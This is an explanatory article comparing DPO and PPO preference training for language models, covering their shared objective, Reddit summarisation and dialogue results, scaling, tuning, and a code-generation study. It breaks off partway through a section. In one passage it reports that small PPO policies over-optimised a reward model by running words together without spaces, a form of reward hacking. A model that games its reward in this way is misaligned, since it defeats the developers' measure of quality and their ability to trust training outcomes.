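# DPO versus PPO: whether preference-optimization rankings hold across model size and data

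## What DPO and PPO do, and what it means to rank them

Preference training is one of the last stages in making a language model. Developers first train the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. To improve this, a person, or another model used in place of a person, picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Training then shifts the model towards the kind of response that was preferred.

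There are two main ways to train a language model on preference comparisons between responses. Reinforcement-learning methods, the best known of which is proximal policy optimization (PPO), first use the comparisons to train a separate model that scores responses, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Direct methods, the best known of which is direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the scoring model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Researchers have compared DPO and PPO many times since DPO appeared in 2023, and which one performs better has varied with model size, data and implementation details. This is surprising at first, because both methods start from the same mathematical objective.

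### From example answers to scores

The usual pipeline starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to make those answers more probable. At this and every later stage, the model is a *policy*, written π(y|x), which assigns a probability to each response y to a prompt x. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it, so a program can compute it exactly, as both PPO and DPO require.

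Good example answers are expensive, and comparisons usually cost less, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. In one of their examples, a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response suggests a polite apology and a new deadline, while the rejected one tells the student to plead a lack of time and let the professor deal with it. A *preference pair* is a prompt with two such responses, one chosen (y_w, for "win") and one rejected (y_l, for "lose").

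Learning from pairs takes some assumption about how comparisons come out. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, or reward, r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal rewards each have an even chance of winning. A one-point lead gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance and a two-point lead gives it 88%, so the model allows for annotators who disagree or make mistakes. Adding ten points to the reward of every response to a prompt would change none of these chances, so the data provide information only about differences in reward. The derivation of DPO relies on this fact.

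The Bradley–Terry assumption does not hold for some pooled preferences. Zeng and colleagues imagine three annotators who each rank three responses consistently. Two prefer the first response to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. But the PPO pipeline and DPO both use Bradley–Terry in their standard forms, so the flaw does not obviously favour either.

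To estimate the scores, developers train a *reward model*. This is typically a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. For each pair, training reduces the loss

L_R = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

which is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one. (Logarithms here are natural ones.) It is ordinary binary classification, and at the end of it there is a function that will score any response, including responses nobody has ever compared.

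### The objective that both methods share

The obvious next move is to train the policy to earn the highest reward it can. This tends to go wrong. The reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it learned from, and a policy that moves far enough away will come upon responses that score highly without being good. It may also collapse into giving one high-scoring answer again and again. Those are the reasons that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give for adding a penalty on distance from a *reference model*, a frozen copy of the policy that is usually the SFT model. The objective is then to maximise

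average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses the policy produces. It is zero when the policy and reference model agree exactly, and it grows as they become more different. β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model.

This problem has an exact solution. The best possible policy is

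π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy, π_opt, multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that rises with the response's reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. This policy is optimal because the objective for a prompt can be rewritten as β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is a penalty that is zero only when the policy equals π_opt.

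For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 1, 0 and −1, and let β be 1. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its reward gives weights of 0.5 × e ≈ 1.36, 0.3, and 0.2 / e ≈ 0.07. Their sum, Z, is about 1.73, and dividing by it gives probabilities of about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.04. This optimal policy still produces the worst response about 4% of the time, but it scores higher under this objective than always giving the best response. It earns an average reward of 0.74 with a KL penalty of 0.19, for a net of 0.55. Always giving the best response earns a reward of 1 with a KL penalty of 0.69, for a net of 0.31, barely above the reference model's 0.30. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy puts almost all its probability on the best response.

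Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible string of text. PPO avoids computing it by searching for the optimum through trial and error, while DPO rearranges the algebra so that Z(x) cancels out.

### One step of PPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues designed PPO for general reinforcement learning and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). When PPO is applied to a language model, one step works as follows.

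The current policy first generates responses to a batch of prompts. These prompts need no labels or existing responses, so they can come from outside the preference data.

The reward model then scores each finished response, and the last token receives that score as its reward. The program usually applies the KL penalty at the same point, subtracting from each token's reward β times the log-ratio between the policy's probability for that token and the reference model's.

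A score of 2 is good on a prompt where the policy usually gets 1, but poor where it usually gets 3. PPO therefore trains another network, the *value network* or critic, to predict the remaining reward from the prompt and the tokens so far. The *advantage* of a token measures how much better the result was than predicted. In its simplest form, it is the reward at that token, plus the predicted value after it, minus the predicted value before it. Most implementations blend this one-step estimate with ones that look further ahead, using a setting called λ. With λ = 0, the estimate relies on the critic's next prediction for all later reward, which keeps it steady but passes on the critic's errors. With λ = 1, it uses the actual reward from the rest of the response instead.

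Next comes the update, which makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less so. Sampling is slow, so PPO makes several passes over the same batch, and during those passes the policy moves away from the version that wrote the responses. Clipping keeps this in check. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the policy now, divided by its probability when the policy wrote it, and let A be the advantage. PPO maximises

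min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" cuts ρ off at the two limits and ε is typically 0.2. Take a token that had probability 0.10 at the time of sampling and turned out well. Raising it to 0.12 improves the objective, and raising it further adds nothing. Because of the minimum, the cut-off applies only to changes that would look like improvements. A change in the wrong direction counts in full. After the passes are over, the updated policy writes a new batch and the cycle starts again.

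Clipping restrains how far the policy moves from its recent version within one batch, while the KL penalty restrains its total drift from the reference model over the whole of training. For language models, the penalty may well be more important. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) found that clipping took effect less than 5% of the time on average, and that turning it off made no meaningful difference to learning.

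All this is heavy machinery. The policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network may all have to sit in memory together. The value network is typically about as large as the policy, and it is awkward to train, because the reward model's score arrives only at the last token while the network has to make predictions at every one, as *DeepSeekMath* (2024) explains. Several related algorithms do without it:

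- REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, treats the whole response as a single action and can compare its reward with a running average of past rewards.
- RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one with the average reward of the others.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimization), introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, also samples a group, then subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation.

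GRPO saves memory, but it often samples far more responses per prompt than PPO, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The *DeepSeekMath* experiments used 64 for each question. PPO is also just one reinforcement-learning algorithm, and a rather elaborate one, so even where DPO beats it, a simpler algorithm might have done better on the same task.

### How DPO does without the reward model

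Rafailov and colleagues start from the formula for the optimum and read it backwards. Usually one has a reward and wants the policy. But the same equation, after taking logarithms, gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Substituting this expression into the model cancels β log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt and is therefore the same for both responses. This removes the one quantity that nobody could compute. In the three-response example, the log-ratios at the optimum are log(0.78 / 0.5) ≈ 0.45 for the first response and log(0.17 / 0.3) ≈ −0.55 for the second. Their difference is 1, which equals the gap between the two rewards.

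So a policy already contains a reward function, and DPO trains it as one. It takes the reward-model loss and puts the policy's own log-ratios where the scores used to be:

L_DPO = −log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

Suppose β is 0.1, and partway through training the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one. The chosen response is then about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected one about 0.37 times. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, σ(0.3) is about 0.574, and the loss for this pair is −log 0.574 ≈ 0.55. The loss was log 2 ≈ 0.69 at the start of training, when the policy and reference model were identical, so the policy has made some progress on this pair.

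Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that depends on how badly the policy currently orders the pair. In the example the weight is σ(−0.3) ≈ 0.43, and it shrinks as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so −1 and −4 would give the same 0.55 as +2 and −1, even though log-ratios of −1 and −4 mean that both responses are less probable than under the reference model.

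DPO trains without a reward model, a value network or sampling, so it is much simpler to run than PPO and needs much less compute. In the original DPO paper's experiments, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters, it also matched or beat PPO.

### Why there is anything to rank

PPO and DPO arrive at the same policy if the reward model and the policy can both represent what they need to, the data are unlimited and the optimisation is exact, as *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) confirms. Any measured difference between the two methods must therefore come from a failure of one or more of these conditions. The conditions fail in different ways and to different degrees from one experiment to the next, so a universal ranking is unlikely.

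The ranking of DPO and PPO can depend on the data. A finite set of preference pairs leaves the true rewards uncertain, and the two methods handle that uncertainty differently because PPO uses a reward model fitted to the pairs, while DPO fits the language model to them directly.

The formula for the optimum also assumes that the policy can represent any probability distribution, which a network with a finite number of parameters cannot do. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when the policy cannot express the true reward, the outcome of DPO depends on how often each comparison occurs in the data. Reward models also have limited capacity, and developers sometimes make them much smaller than the policy. Shi and colleagues mention a well-known case with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and a policy of 175 billion.

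The two methods also differ in how hard they are to optimise. PPO searches with noisy samples and has many interacting settings, so a run may stop well short of the optimum. DPO is easier to run, but it also has settings to choose, including β and the learning rate, and its loss can fall without improving the responses.

The remaining difference is where the responses come from. PPO is *online*, which means it trains on responses sampled from the policy as it learns. Standard DPO is *offline*, which means it trains on a fixed set of responses collected beforehand. *DeepSeekMath* observes that this makes little difference early in training, because the policy still resembles the SFT model, but matters more as the policy changes. Ideally the fixed responses come from the reference model, but in practice people reuse public datasets written by other models. Rafailov and colleagues recommend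 fine-tuning on the chosen responses first in that case, to bring the reference model closer to the data.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, use a small example to show that DPO can favour a response that is absent from its preference data. The reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and a third a probability of zero, and the dataset holds a single pair, in which the first response beat the second. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the second response has probability zero, so a policy that gives the first response 0.1 and the third 0.9 fits the data perfectly. PPO cannot arrive at this policy, because giving the third response any probability would incur an infinite KL penalty.

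The example depends on that probability being exactly zero. A real language model gives every response some probability, however small, and the equivalence theorem of Rafailov and colleagues assumes this. Still, the example points to a real problem. In DPO, a preference pair pushes probability away from the rejected response but doesn't specify where it should go. Under PPO, if the policy began to produce the third response, the reward model and the KL penalty would both act on it, though the reward model could score it wrongly too.

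The DPO loss does not require old data, however. In each round of *iterative DPO*, the current policy writes new responses, a reward model or a test (such as running a piece of code) labels them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. Fully online DPO samples new pairs throughout training. Comparing PPO with standard DPO changes both the training loss and the source of the responses, so a win for PPO could be due to either. Iterative DPO helps separate the two effects because it keeps the DPO loss but trains on new responses.

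Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the equivalence breaks down when the reference model gives a rejected response so much more probability than the chosen one that even the optimal policy still ranks it higher. Their argument assumes that each pair has one settled winner. If the labels are instead noisy draws from the Bradley–Terry model, as the derivation assumes, both methods have the same optimum whichever response is more probable under the reference model. The argument is better read as a warning about real datasets, where most pairs have a single label, than as evidence of an error in the algebra.

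### What a comparison can show

Ranking DPO and PPO in a single experiment, with one model on one dataset, doesn't show whether the ranking would hold under other conditions. Testing that requires repeating the comparison under those conditions, and some of the possible results would be much more useful than others.

In an invented example, method A scores 60 and method B scores 55 on a model with 1 billion parameters. If they score 72 and 67 at 10 billion parameters, the order and the gap are both unchanged. If they score 72 and 71, the order is the same but the gap has shrunk from five points to one. If they score 71 and 74, B now scores higher. This is a *rank reversal*, a change in which of two methods scores higher when a condition, here model size, changes.

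A developer who only wants to know which method to pick can tolerate a change in the size of the gap between them. The size matters more to a developer deciding whether PPO's advantage justifies keeping four networks in memory, since one point may not be enough. A rank reversal is worse for both, because the small experiment would have led them to choose the wrong method. A shrinking gap does not necessarily lead to a reversal, since scores with a ceiling tend to bunch together as models improve, and two methods can converge without crossing. Repeated runs of the same method also give somewhat different scores, so a half-point lead that changes sign may only reflect variation between runs.

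Model size is only one of the conditions that can change. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) separates the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts used for training the policy. Standard DPO uses no separate reward model or policy-training prompts, so only PPO can gain from a larger reward model or from extra prompts that resemble the final test. This makes a fair comparison hard to define. Even if both methods get the same preference pairs, researchers must still choose the size of PPO's reward model and the prompts it trains on, and different choices may produce a different winner.

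Batch size, learning rate, the number of passes over the data and when training stops also affect the result, and the best values for one method may not suit the other. Even β, which means the same thing in both formulas, may need a different value in each when conditions are not ideal. Comparing carefully tuned DPO with PPO on default settings therefore measures the difference in tuning as much as the difference between the methods.

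Finally, the ranking can depend on the metric. Some studies measure accuracy on problems with known answers. Others report a *win rate*, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's response to a comparison response. The judge is often another language model, whose preferences can differ from people's. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4, given a simple prompt, preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. A third measure is reward, which can mislead unless the KL divergence is reported with it, because a policy can usually gain a little more reward by moving far from the reference model.

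## Reddit summarisation: one task, different winners

Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary headed "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). In 2020 OpenAI researchers built a preference-training task in which a model reads a post and writes this summary, and many comparisons of DPO and PPO have used it since. The public data contain about 117,000 posts with human-written summaries and about 93,000 preference pairs, in which a person chose between two summaries of the same post. Experimenters normally use the human-written summaries for SFT and the preference pairs to train both the reward model and the DPO policy. During PPO, the policy writes new summaries of the SFT posts, so PPO trains on prompts that DPO does not use.

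Models are usually scored by their win rate against summaries written by Reddit users. A 50% win rate means the judge rates the model about as good as the users. Because the papers use the same posts and preference pairs, differences in their results must come mainly from the model, code, settings or judge.

### DPO's first win

Rafailov and colleagues started both methods from the same SFT version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and used GPT-4 as the judge. DPO won about 61% of its comparisons with the human summaries and PPO won 57%.

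Both figures come from a sampling temperature of 0. Temperature controls how random generation is: at 0 the model always picks its most probable next token, and at 1 it samples from its unmodified probabilities. As the temperature rose, PPO's win rate eventually fell to about the level of GPT-J without fine-tuning, while DPO's fell much less. The four-point gap therefore compares the two methods at PPO's best temperature, and DPO's lead would have been much larger at temperature 1.

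Rafailov and colleagues also asked people to choose directly between a DPO summary and a PPO summary, and DPO was preferred in 58% of 272 responses. The standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a proportion p from n independent trials. Here it is about 3 points, so DPO's result is more than two and a half standard errors above an even split. This is better evidence for DPO than the four-point difference in win rates.

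GPT-4 judged the same comparison between DPO and PPO twice. When instructed to consider only how well each summary covered the important points, it chose DPO's summary 47% of the time, which puts PPO slightly ahead. Adding conciseness to the instructions raised DPO's share to 54%. Both figures are close to an even split, but this small change in the prompt changed the nominal winner. Rafailov and colleagues used the second prompt for their main results because GPT-4's judgments with it matched people's better overall.

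A smaller experiment in the same paper shows more clearly how well each method optimises. GPT-2-large, a much smaller model, continued film reviews, and the true reward was a sentiment classifier's score for how positive each continuation was. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores instead of a learned reward model. Reward-model errors therefore cannot explain the result. Since the two methods share the same ideal solution, these PPO runs most likely stopped short of it.

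The paper's dialogue experiment provides less evidence about PPO. It used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains 170,000 conversations, each ending in two replies with one marked as preferred. Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open models in many sizes. For PPO, they tried a publicly available model but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia model, which had received no preference training.

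Best-of-128 sampling, which draws 128 replies from the SFT model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, served as a stand-in for PPO. DPO matched or slightly beat it. Best-of-128 gives a rough idea of what a reward model can deliver, but it does not update the policy, so the result cannot show how DPO would have compared with a working PPO model.

### Two PPO scores ten points apart

Ahmadian and colleagues trained larger Pythia models, with 6.9 billion parameters, on the Reddit task. PPO and DPO nearly tied, with win rates of 67.6% and 66.6%. RLOO, one of the simpler alternatives to PPO, beat both, reaching 74.2% with two responses per prompt and 77.9% with four.

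A month later a different PPO implementation did far better. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, set out to reproduce OpenAI's 2020 results with Pythia models and documented more than 20 choices that such a reproduction involves. Some of these look trivial but affect whether PPO works at all:

- The reward model learns a meaningful score only at the marker that ends a summary. If the policy runs to the length limit without producing the marker, the program replaces the score with −1. This also teaches the policy to stop.
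- The value network starts as a copy of the reward model, which gives it a sensible first guess.
- Dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, has to be off. Otherwise PPO's probability ratio would differ from 1 before the policy had changed.

Huang and colleagues report that a GPT judge preferred their best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human ones nearly 80% of the time. In *REBEL*, Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) list this result as 77.6%, alongside their own DPO result of 68.4%. Their reinforcement-learning algorithm, also called REBEL, scored 78.1%. It trains the policy to predict the difference in reward between two responses.

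| Method at 6.9 billion parameters | Win rate | Source of the result | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses | 77.9% | Ahmadian and colleagues | GPT-4 |
| PPO | 77.6% | Huang and colleagues, as listed by Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5 |
| DPO | 68.4% | Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 |
| PPO | 67.6% | Ahmadian and colleagues | GPT-4 |
| DPO | 66.6% | Ahmadian and colleagues | GPT-4 |

The winner depends on which PPO result one uses. Ahmadian and colleagues report 67.6% for PPO, which is one point above their DPO result and 0.8 points below the DPO result from Gao and colleagues, with RLOO far ahead of both methods. Huang and colleagues report 77.6% for PPO, which is level with RLOO and 9.2 or 11 points above DPO, depending on the DPO result used. The table in *REBEL* combines RLOO results from Ahmadian and colleagues with the PPO result from Huang and colleagues. If it had also used the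 PPO result from Ahmadian and colleagues, DPO would have come out marginally ahead of PPO.

These figures come from evaluations that differ too much for a precise comparison. Ahmadian and colleagues used GPT-4 on 1,000 test posts and told it that a good summary is "both precise and concise". Gao and colleagues used GPT-4 on 600 test posts, with a prompt that asked about accuracy, coverage and coherence but did not mention concision. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 on validation posts rather than test posts. Their "nearly 80%" also refers to their best model, which may mean the best of four runs, whereas Gao and colleagues averaged their DPO result over three runs. Rafailov and colleagues' results shifted by seven points between two judging prompts, which shows how much such differences can matter. The 9.2-point lead for PPO therefore compares results obtained under different conditions.

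RLOO's 10.3-point lead comes from a fairer comparison, because Ahmadian and colleagues used the same reward model, posts and judge for both algorithms. But their PPO may not represent PPO in general. It trained for 600 steps on batches of 512, or about 307,000 summaries, while Huang and colleagues' version trained on a million, and the two implementations used different KL penalties. PPO without clipping and with λ set to 1 scored 70.4%, higher than the full version.

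The same paper's dialogue results also suggest a problem with its PPO runs. On Anthropic's data, DPO beat PPO by 39.0% to 29.2% with Pythia and by 61.9% to 32.0% with Llama-7B, an open model from Meta. PPO's replies in the Llama experiment averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 104.4 for DPO and 60.6 for RLOO with four samples. RLOO reached a win rate of 64.1% with the same reward model, so the reward model was good enough to train a policy that gave much better replies.

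Ahmadian and colleagues blame PPO's design. They argue that its value network introduces errors in order to reduce noise in the updates, which is hardly a problem for a well-trained language model. They found that PPO earned less reward as λ fell from 1 towards 0, which made it rely more on the value network. But Huang and colleagues kept the value network, with λ at 0.95, and still obtained a strong summarisation model. The two papers suggest that PPO can do well on this task but is easier to get wrong than RLOO. A separate study of code generation and dialogue tests several of PPO's components one at a time.

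### The same order at three model sizes

The table in *REBEL* also covers smaller models, which makes it one of the few direct sources on whether the ranking changes with size.

| Policy size | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO | PPO's lead over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 24.9% | 42.7% | 47.2% | 51.7% | 9.0 points |
| 2.8 billion | 28.2% | 53.7% | 63.1% | 67.4% | 13.7 points |
| 6.9 billion | 45.2% | 68.4% | not listed | 77.6% (from Huang and colleagues) | 9.2 points |

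PPO leads in every row, and its lead grows and then shrinks. The 6.9-billion row is the mismatched comparison discussed above. For the other two rows, Gao and colleagues ran both methods themselves, using code based on Huang and colleagues', and averaged three runs scored by the same judge. The standard deviations between runs were below two points, so PPO's lead at these sizes is unlikely to be the result of one unusual run.

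The table does not support a claim that PPO's lead over DPO grows or shrinks with scale. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (Chang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) also trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models on the task. It shares several authors with *REBEL* and used the same judging prompt and nearly the same settings. DPO scored 52.6% and PPO 62.3%, a lead of 9.7 points, compared with 13.7 in *REBEL*. This four-point difference between two very similar experiments at one size is about as large as the variation in the lead between sizes in *REBEL*.

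The reward model also changed between rows, because Gao and colleagues gave each policy a reward model of the same size. Larger PPO policies therefore had better reward models too. Huang and colleagues found that reward models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters agreed with human choices on 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% of validation pairs. PPO's improvement with size combines the effects of a larger policy and a larger reward model, and the table does not show how much each contributed.

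The training procedure also changed with model size. At 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, Gao and colleagues used low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave the original weights fixed and train a smaller set of added ones. At 6.9 billion, they trained all the weights. It is unclear how long PPO trained at the smaller sizes. The settings list one pass over the posts, but the training curves for the 2.8-billion model cover 2,000 steps. At 512 summaries per step, that would be almost nine passes and about a million summaries, roughly as many as in Huang and colleagues' runs.

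DPO may also have had a poor setting for β, the strength of the KL penalty, just as Ahmadian and colleagues' PPO may have been badly tuned. Gao and colleagues used 0.05 for both methods. At 2.8 billion parameters, the DPO policy ended with a KL divergence of 64.3 from the SFT model, against 27.2 for PPO. Chang and colleagues used the same β and measured 37.3 for DPO and 16.3 for PPO. A higher β would have kept DPO closer to its starting point and might have improved its summaries, but each paper lists only one value.

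In the same 2.8-billion-parameter experiment in *REBEL*, the reward model scored the DPO and PPO summaries almost equally, at 2.40 and 2.37 on average, even though PPO led by 13.7 points when GPT-4 was the judge. The DPO policy had moved much further from the SFT model than the PPO policy had, and reward scores are less reliable far from that model. At 1.4 billion parameters PPO led on both measures, with an average reward of 1.74 against 0.10 for DPO.

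Iterative DPO, which trains on new summaries, closed half the gap between standard DPO and PPO at 1.4 billion parameters and about two-thirds of it at 2.8 billion. Much of PPO's advantage in these experiments therefore came from training on new summaries, which DPO can also do, although PPO still led iterative DPO by more than four points at both sizes.

One possible reason for the rest of PPO's lead is that a separate reward model learns more from the preference pairs than DPO does. Huang and colleagues trained DPO models on the same pairs as their reward models, in the same order, and used the log-ratios in the DPO policies as reward scores. These scores were less accurate on validation pairs than the reward models' scores, at all three sizes and across four runs. Chang and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy at 2.8 billion parameters when they trained all the weights, with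 65.9% for DPO and 66.2% for the reward model. With low-rank adapters, DPO was more accurate, at 66.1% against 62.9%. The explanation may therefore hold only for some training setups.

### Unstable small models and other tests

PPO was less dependable at the smallest model size Huang and colleagues tried. Two of their runs with 1-billion-parameter models reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85. Both got higher rewards, even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. The policies had over-optimised the reward model by learning to run words together into long strings without spaces, which it scored highly.

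The 1-billion-parameter reward model gave PPO a weak training signal. It agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance, whereas the 2.8- and 6.9-billion models agreed on 73% and 77%. A researcher who ran PPO once at 1 billion parameters could have concluded that it was useless, when another random seed would have produced a sensible model. The 1.4-billion runs in *REBEL* showed no such collapse, so small models don't always have this problem.

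Chang and colleagues tested scaling on Anthropic's dialogue data, with Pythia models of 125 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Their main interest was DR-PO, a variant of PPO that starts some of its practice responses partway through an existing one, so that the policy learns to continue good text as well as begin it. Again the reward model grew with the policy. According to their description of the plotted win rates, SFT and DPO improved at similar rates, while PPO and DR-PO gained more between 1 and 6.9 billion parameters. DR-PO beat the other methods. A steeper improvement for PPO would favour it at larger scale, but three model sizes, with reward models that also improved, are weak evidence for extrapolating.

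This trend is hard to reconcile with Ahmadian and colleagues' result on the same dataset, where DPO beat PPO by almost ten points at 6.9 billion parameters. The two teams used different code and settings, and PPO produced very short replies in one of Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that implementation explains at least part of the discrepancy.

Two of the papers also tested their Reddit-trained models on news articles, without further training. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO beat PPO by 36% to 26% at temperature 0. Chang and colleagues found that PPO beat DPO by 8.5% to 6.0% at 2.8 billion parameters. In each paper, the method that did better on Reddit posts also did better on news. The news test therefore gives little independent evidence about which method generalises better, since it may only reflect which policy was already better.

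### Seventeen algorithms with equal tuning budgets

A natural response to these disagreements is to tune every method equally hard. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) did this for seventeen algorithms by their own count, though their results table has eighteen rows. They carried out more than 3,500 training runs on Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma models. For each algorithm, they tried three values each of the learning rate, the weight of the KL penalty, and one setting specific to that algorithm.

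They measured win rates against the SFT model rather than against human summaries, so their figures are not comparable with the earlier ones. These are some of the results with the 2-billion-parameter reward model:

| Method | Reddit summaries | Anthropic dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 62% | 67% |
| PPO | 54% | 57% |
| IPO | 66% | 48% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 66% | 64% |
| GRPO | 65% | 63% |

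DPO beat PPO on both tasks, by 8 and 10 points, and by 11 and 10 points in a second set of results listed under a 7-billion-parameter reward model. REINFORCE and GRPO also beat PPO, which fits Ahmadian and colleagues' finding that simpler reinforcement-learning algorithms can do better.

IPO (identity preference optimization) changed rank the most between tasks. It is a relative of DPO that uses a squared loss to aim for a fixed margin between the chosen and rejected responses. It tied for first on Reddit summaries but came thirteenth of eighteen on dialogue, where it did slightly worse than the SFT model, with a 48% win rate. Spangher and colleagues nevertheless include IPO among their "consistently top-performing" algorithms.

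Each win rate comes from only 200 prompts, so chance could account for some of these differences. If the DPO and PPO results on Reddit summaries are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference between them is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 200) ≈ 0.049

or 4.9 points. The 8-point gap is about 1.6 standard errors. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about one time in ten. The 10-point gap on dialogue is about 2.1 standard errors, and IPO's 18-point fall between tasks is about 3.7. The fall is therefore much harder to put down to chance than DPO's lead on summaries.

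The samples are not independent, because all the methods answered the same prompts. If DPO and PPO tend to succeed on the same prompts, the uncertainty in the difference between them is smaller than this calculation suggests. But the calculation also leaves out variation between training runs, which would increase the uncertainty.

The judge, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, was right only about 70% of the time. Random mistakes would pull every win rate towards 50% and make real differences look smaller. At 70% accuracy, true win rates of 80% and 60% would appear as 62% and 54%, the figures for DPO and PPO on summaries. A consistent bias, such as one towards longer answers, could instead favour one method.

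Equal budgets do not guarantee equally good tuning, either. PPO has more settings than DPO, so a search over three of them covers a smaller share of the settings that matter. For PPO, the method-specific setting in this search was the sampling temperature, and λ and the clipping limit were not varied. Most methods did best at 10⁻⁷, the lowest learning rate in the planned search, so lower rates might have improved them further and changed their ranking.

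Finally, Spangher and colleagues used online DPO, while most of the comparisons above used the standard offline form. The closest method among them is the iterative DPO in *REBEL*, which trailed PPO on the same Reddit task by 4.5 points at 1.4 billion parameters and 4.3 points at 2.8 billion, whereas Spangher and colleagues' online DPO led PPO by 8 points at 2 billion. Model size is unlikely to explain the difference, since 2 billion lies between the two sizes at which PPO won. The base models, tuning, judges and comparison responses also differed, and any of these could have changed which method won.

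## Code generation and safe dialogue: the Tsinghua study of 2024

Two implementations of PPO scored ten points apart on Reddit summaries, so some details of the algorithm probably matter a lot. Xu and colleagues, based largely at Tsinghua University in Beijing, tried to find out which. They began by asking why DPO and its relatives often had the best results on academic benchmarks when commercial systems such as ChatGPT and Claude relied on reward models and algorithms like PPO. They argue that academic PPO runs left out details the algorithm needs, and that DPO's loss has a built-in limitation.

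The Tsinghua researchers compared the methods on two dialogue tasks and two programming tasks. One dialogue task used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, and the other used SafeRLHF, a dataset in which many prompts invite a harmful answer and people judged responses for both safety and helpfulness. For dialogue, PPO used a reward model trained on preference pairs.

The programming tasks were APPS, which has problems at introductory, interview and competition level, and CodeContests, which has problems from programming competitions. These tasks needed no reward model because the training program ran each piece of code on the problem's test cases and based the reward on the outcome. The policies ranged from Llama models with 7 billion parameters to the 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, Meta's family of models for programming.

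### Three details that decide the winner

Xu and colleagues tested PPO's components on the introductory APPS problems with the 34-billion-parameter model. They measured pass@5, the share of problems for which at least one of five attempts passes the tests. The model scored 38.6% after SFT alone, 18.0% with plain PPO, and 44.4% with PPO plus three additions. Iterative DPO scored 34.2%, about 16 points above plain PPO and 10 points below the full version. The ranking of the two methods therefore depended on the version of PPO, even with the same model and problems.

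The first addition was advantage normalisation, which subtracts the batch's mean advantage from each advantage and divides by the standard deviation. For example, advantages of 9, 1, 1 and 1 have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 3.5, so they become roughly 1.7, −0.6, −0.6 and −0.6. Multiplying the rewards by ten would give the same four numbers, so the size of the update no longer depends on the units of the reward. The advantages of the three mediocre responses also become negative, so PPO now makes those responses less probable instead of slightly more probable.

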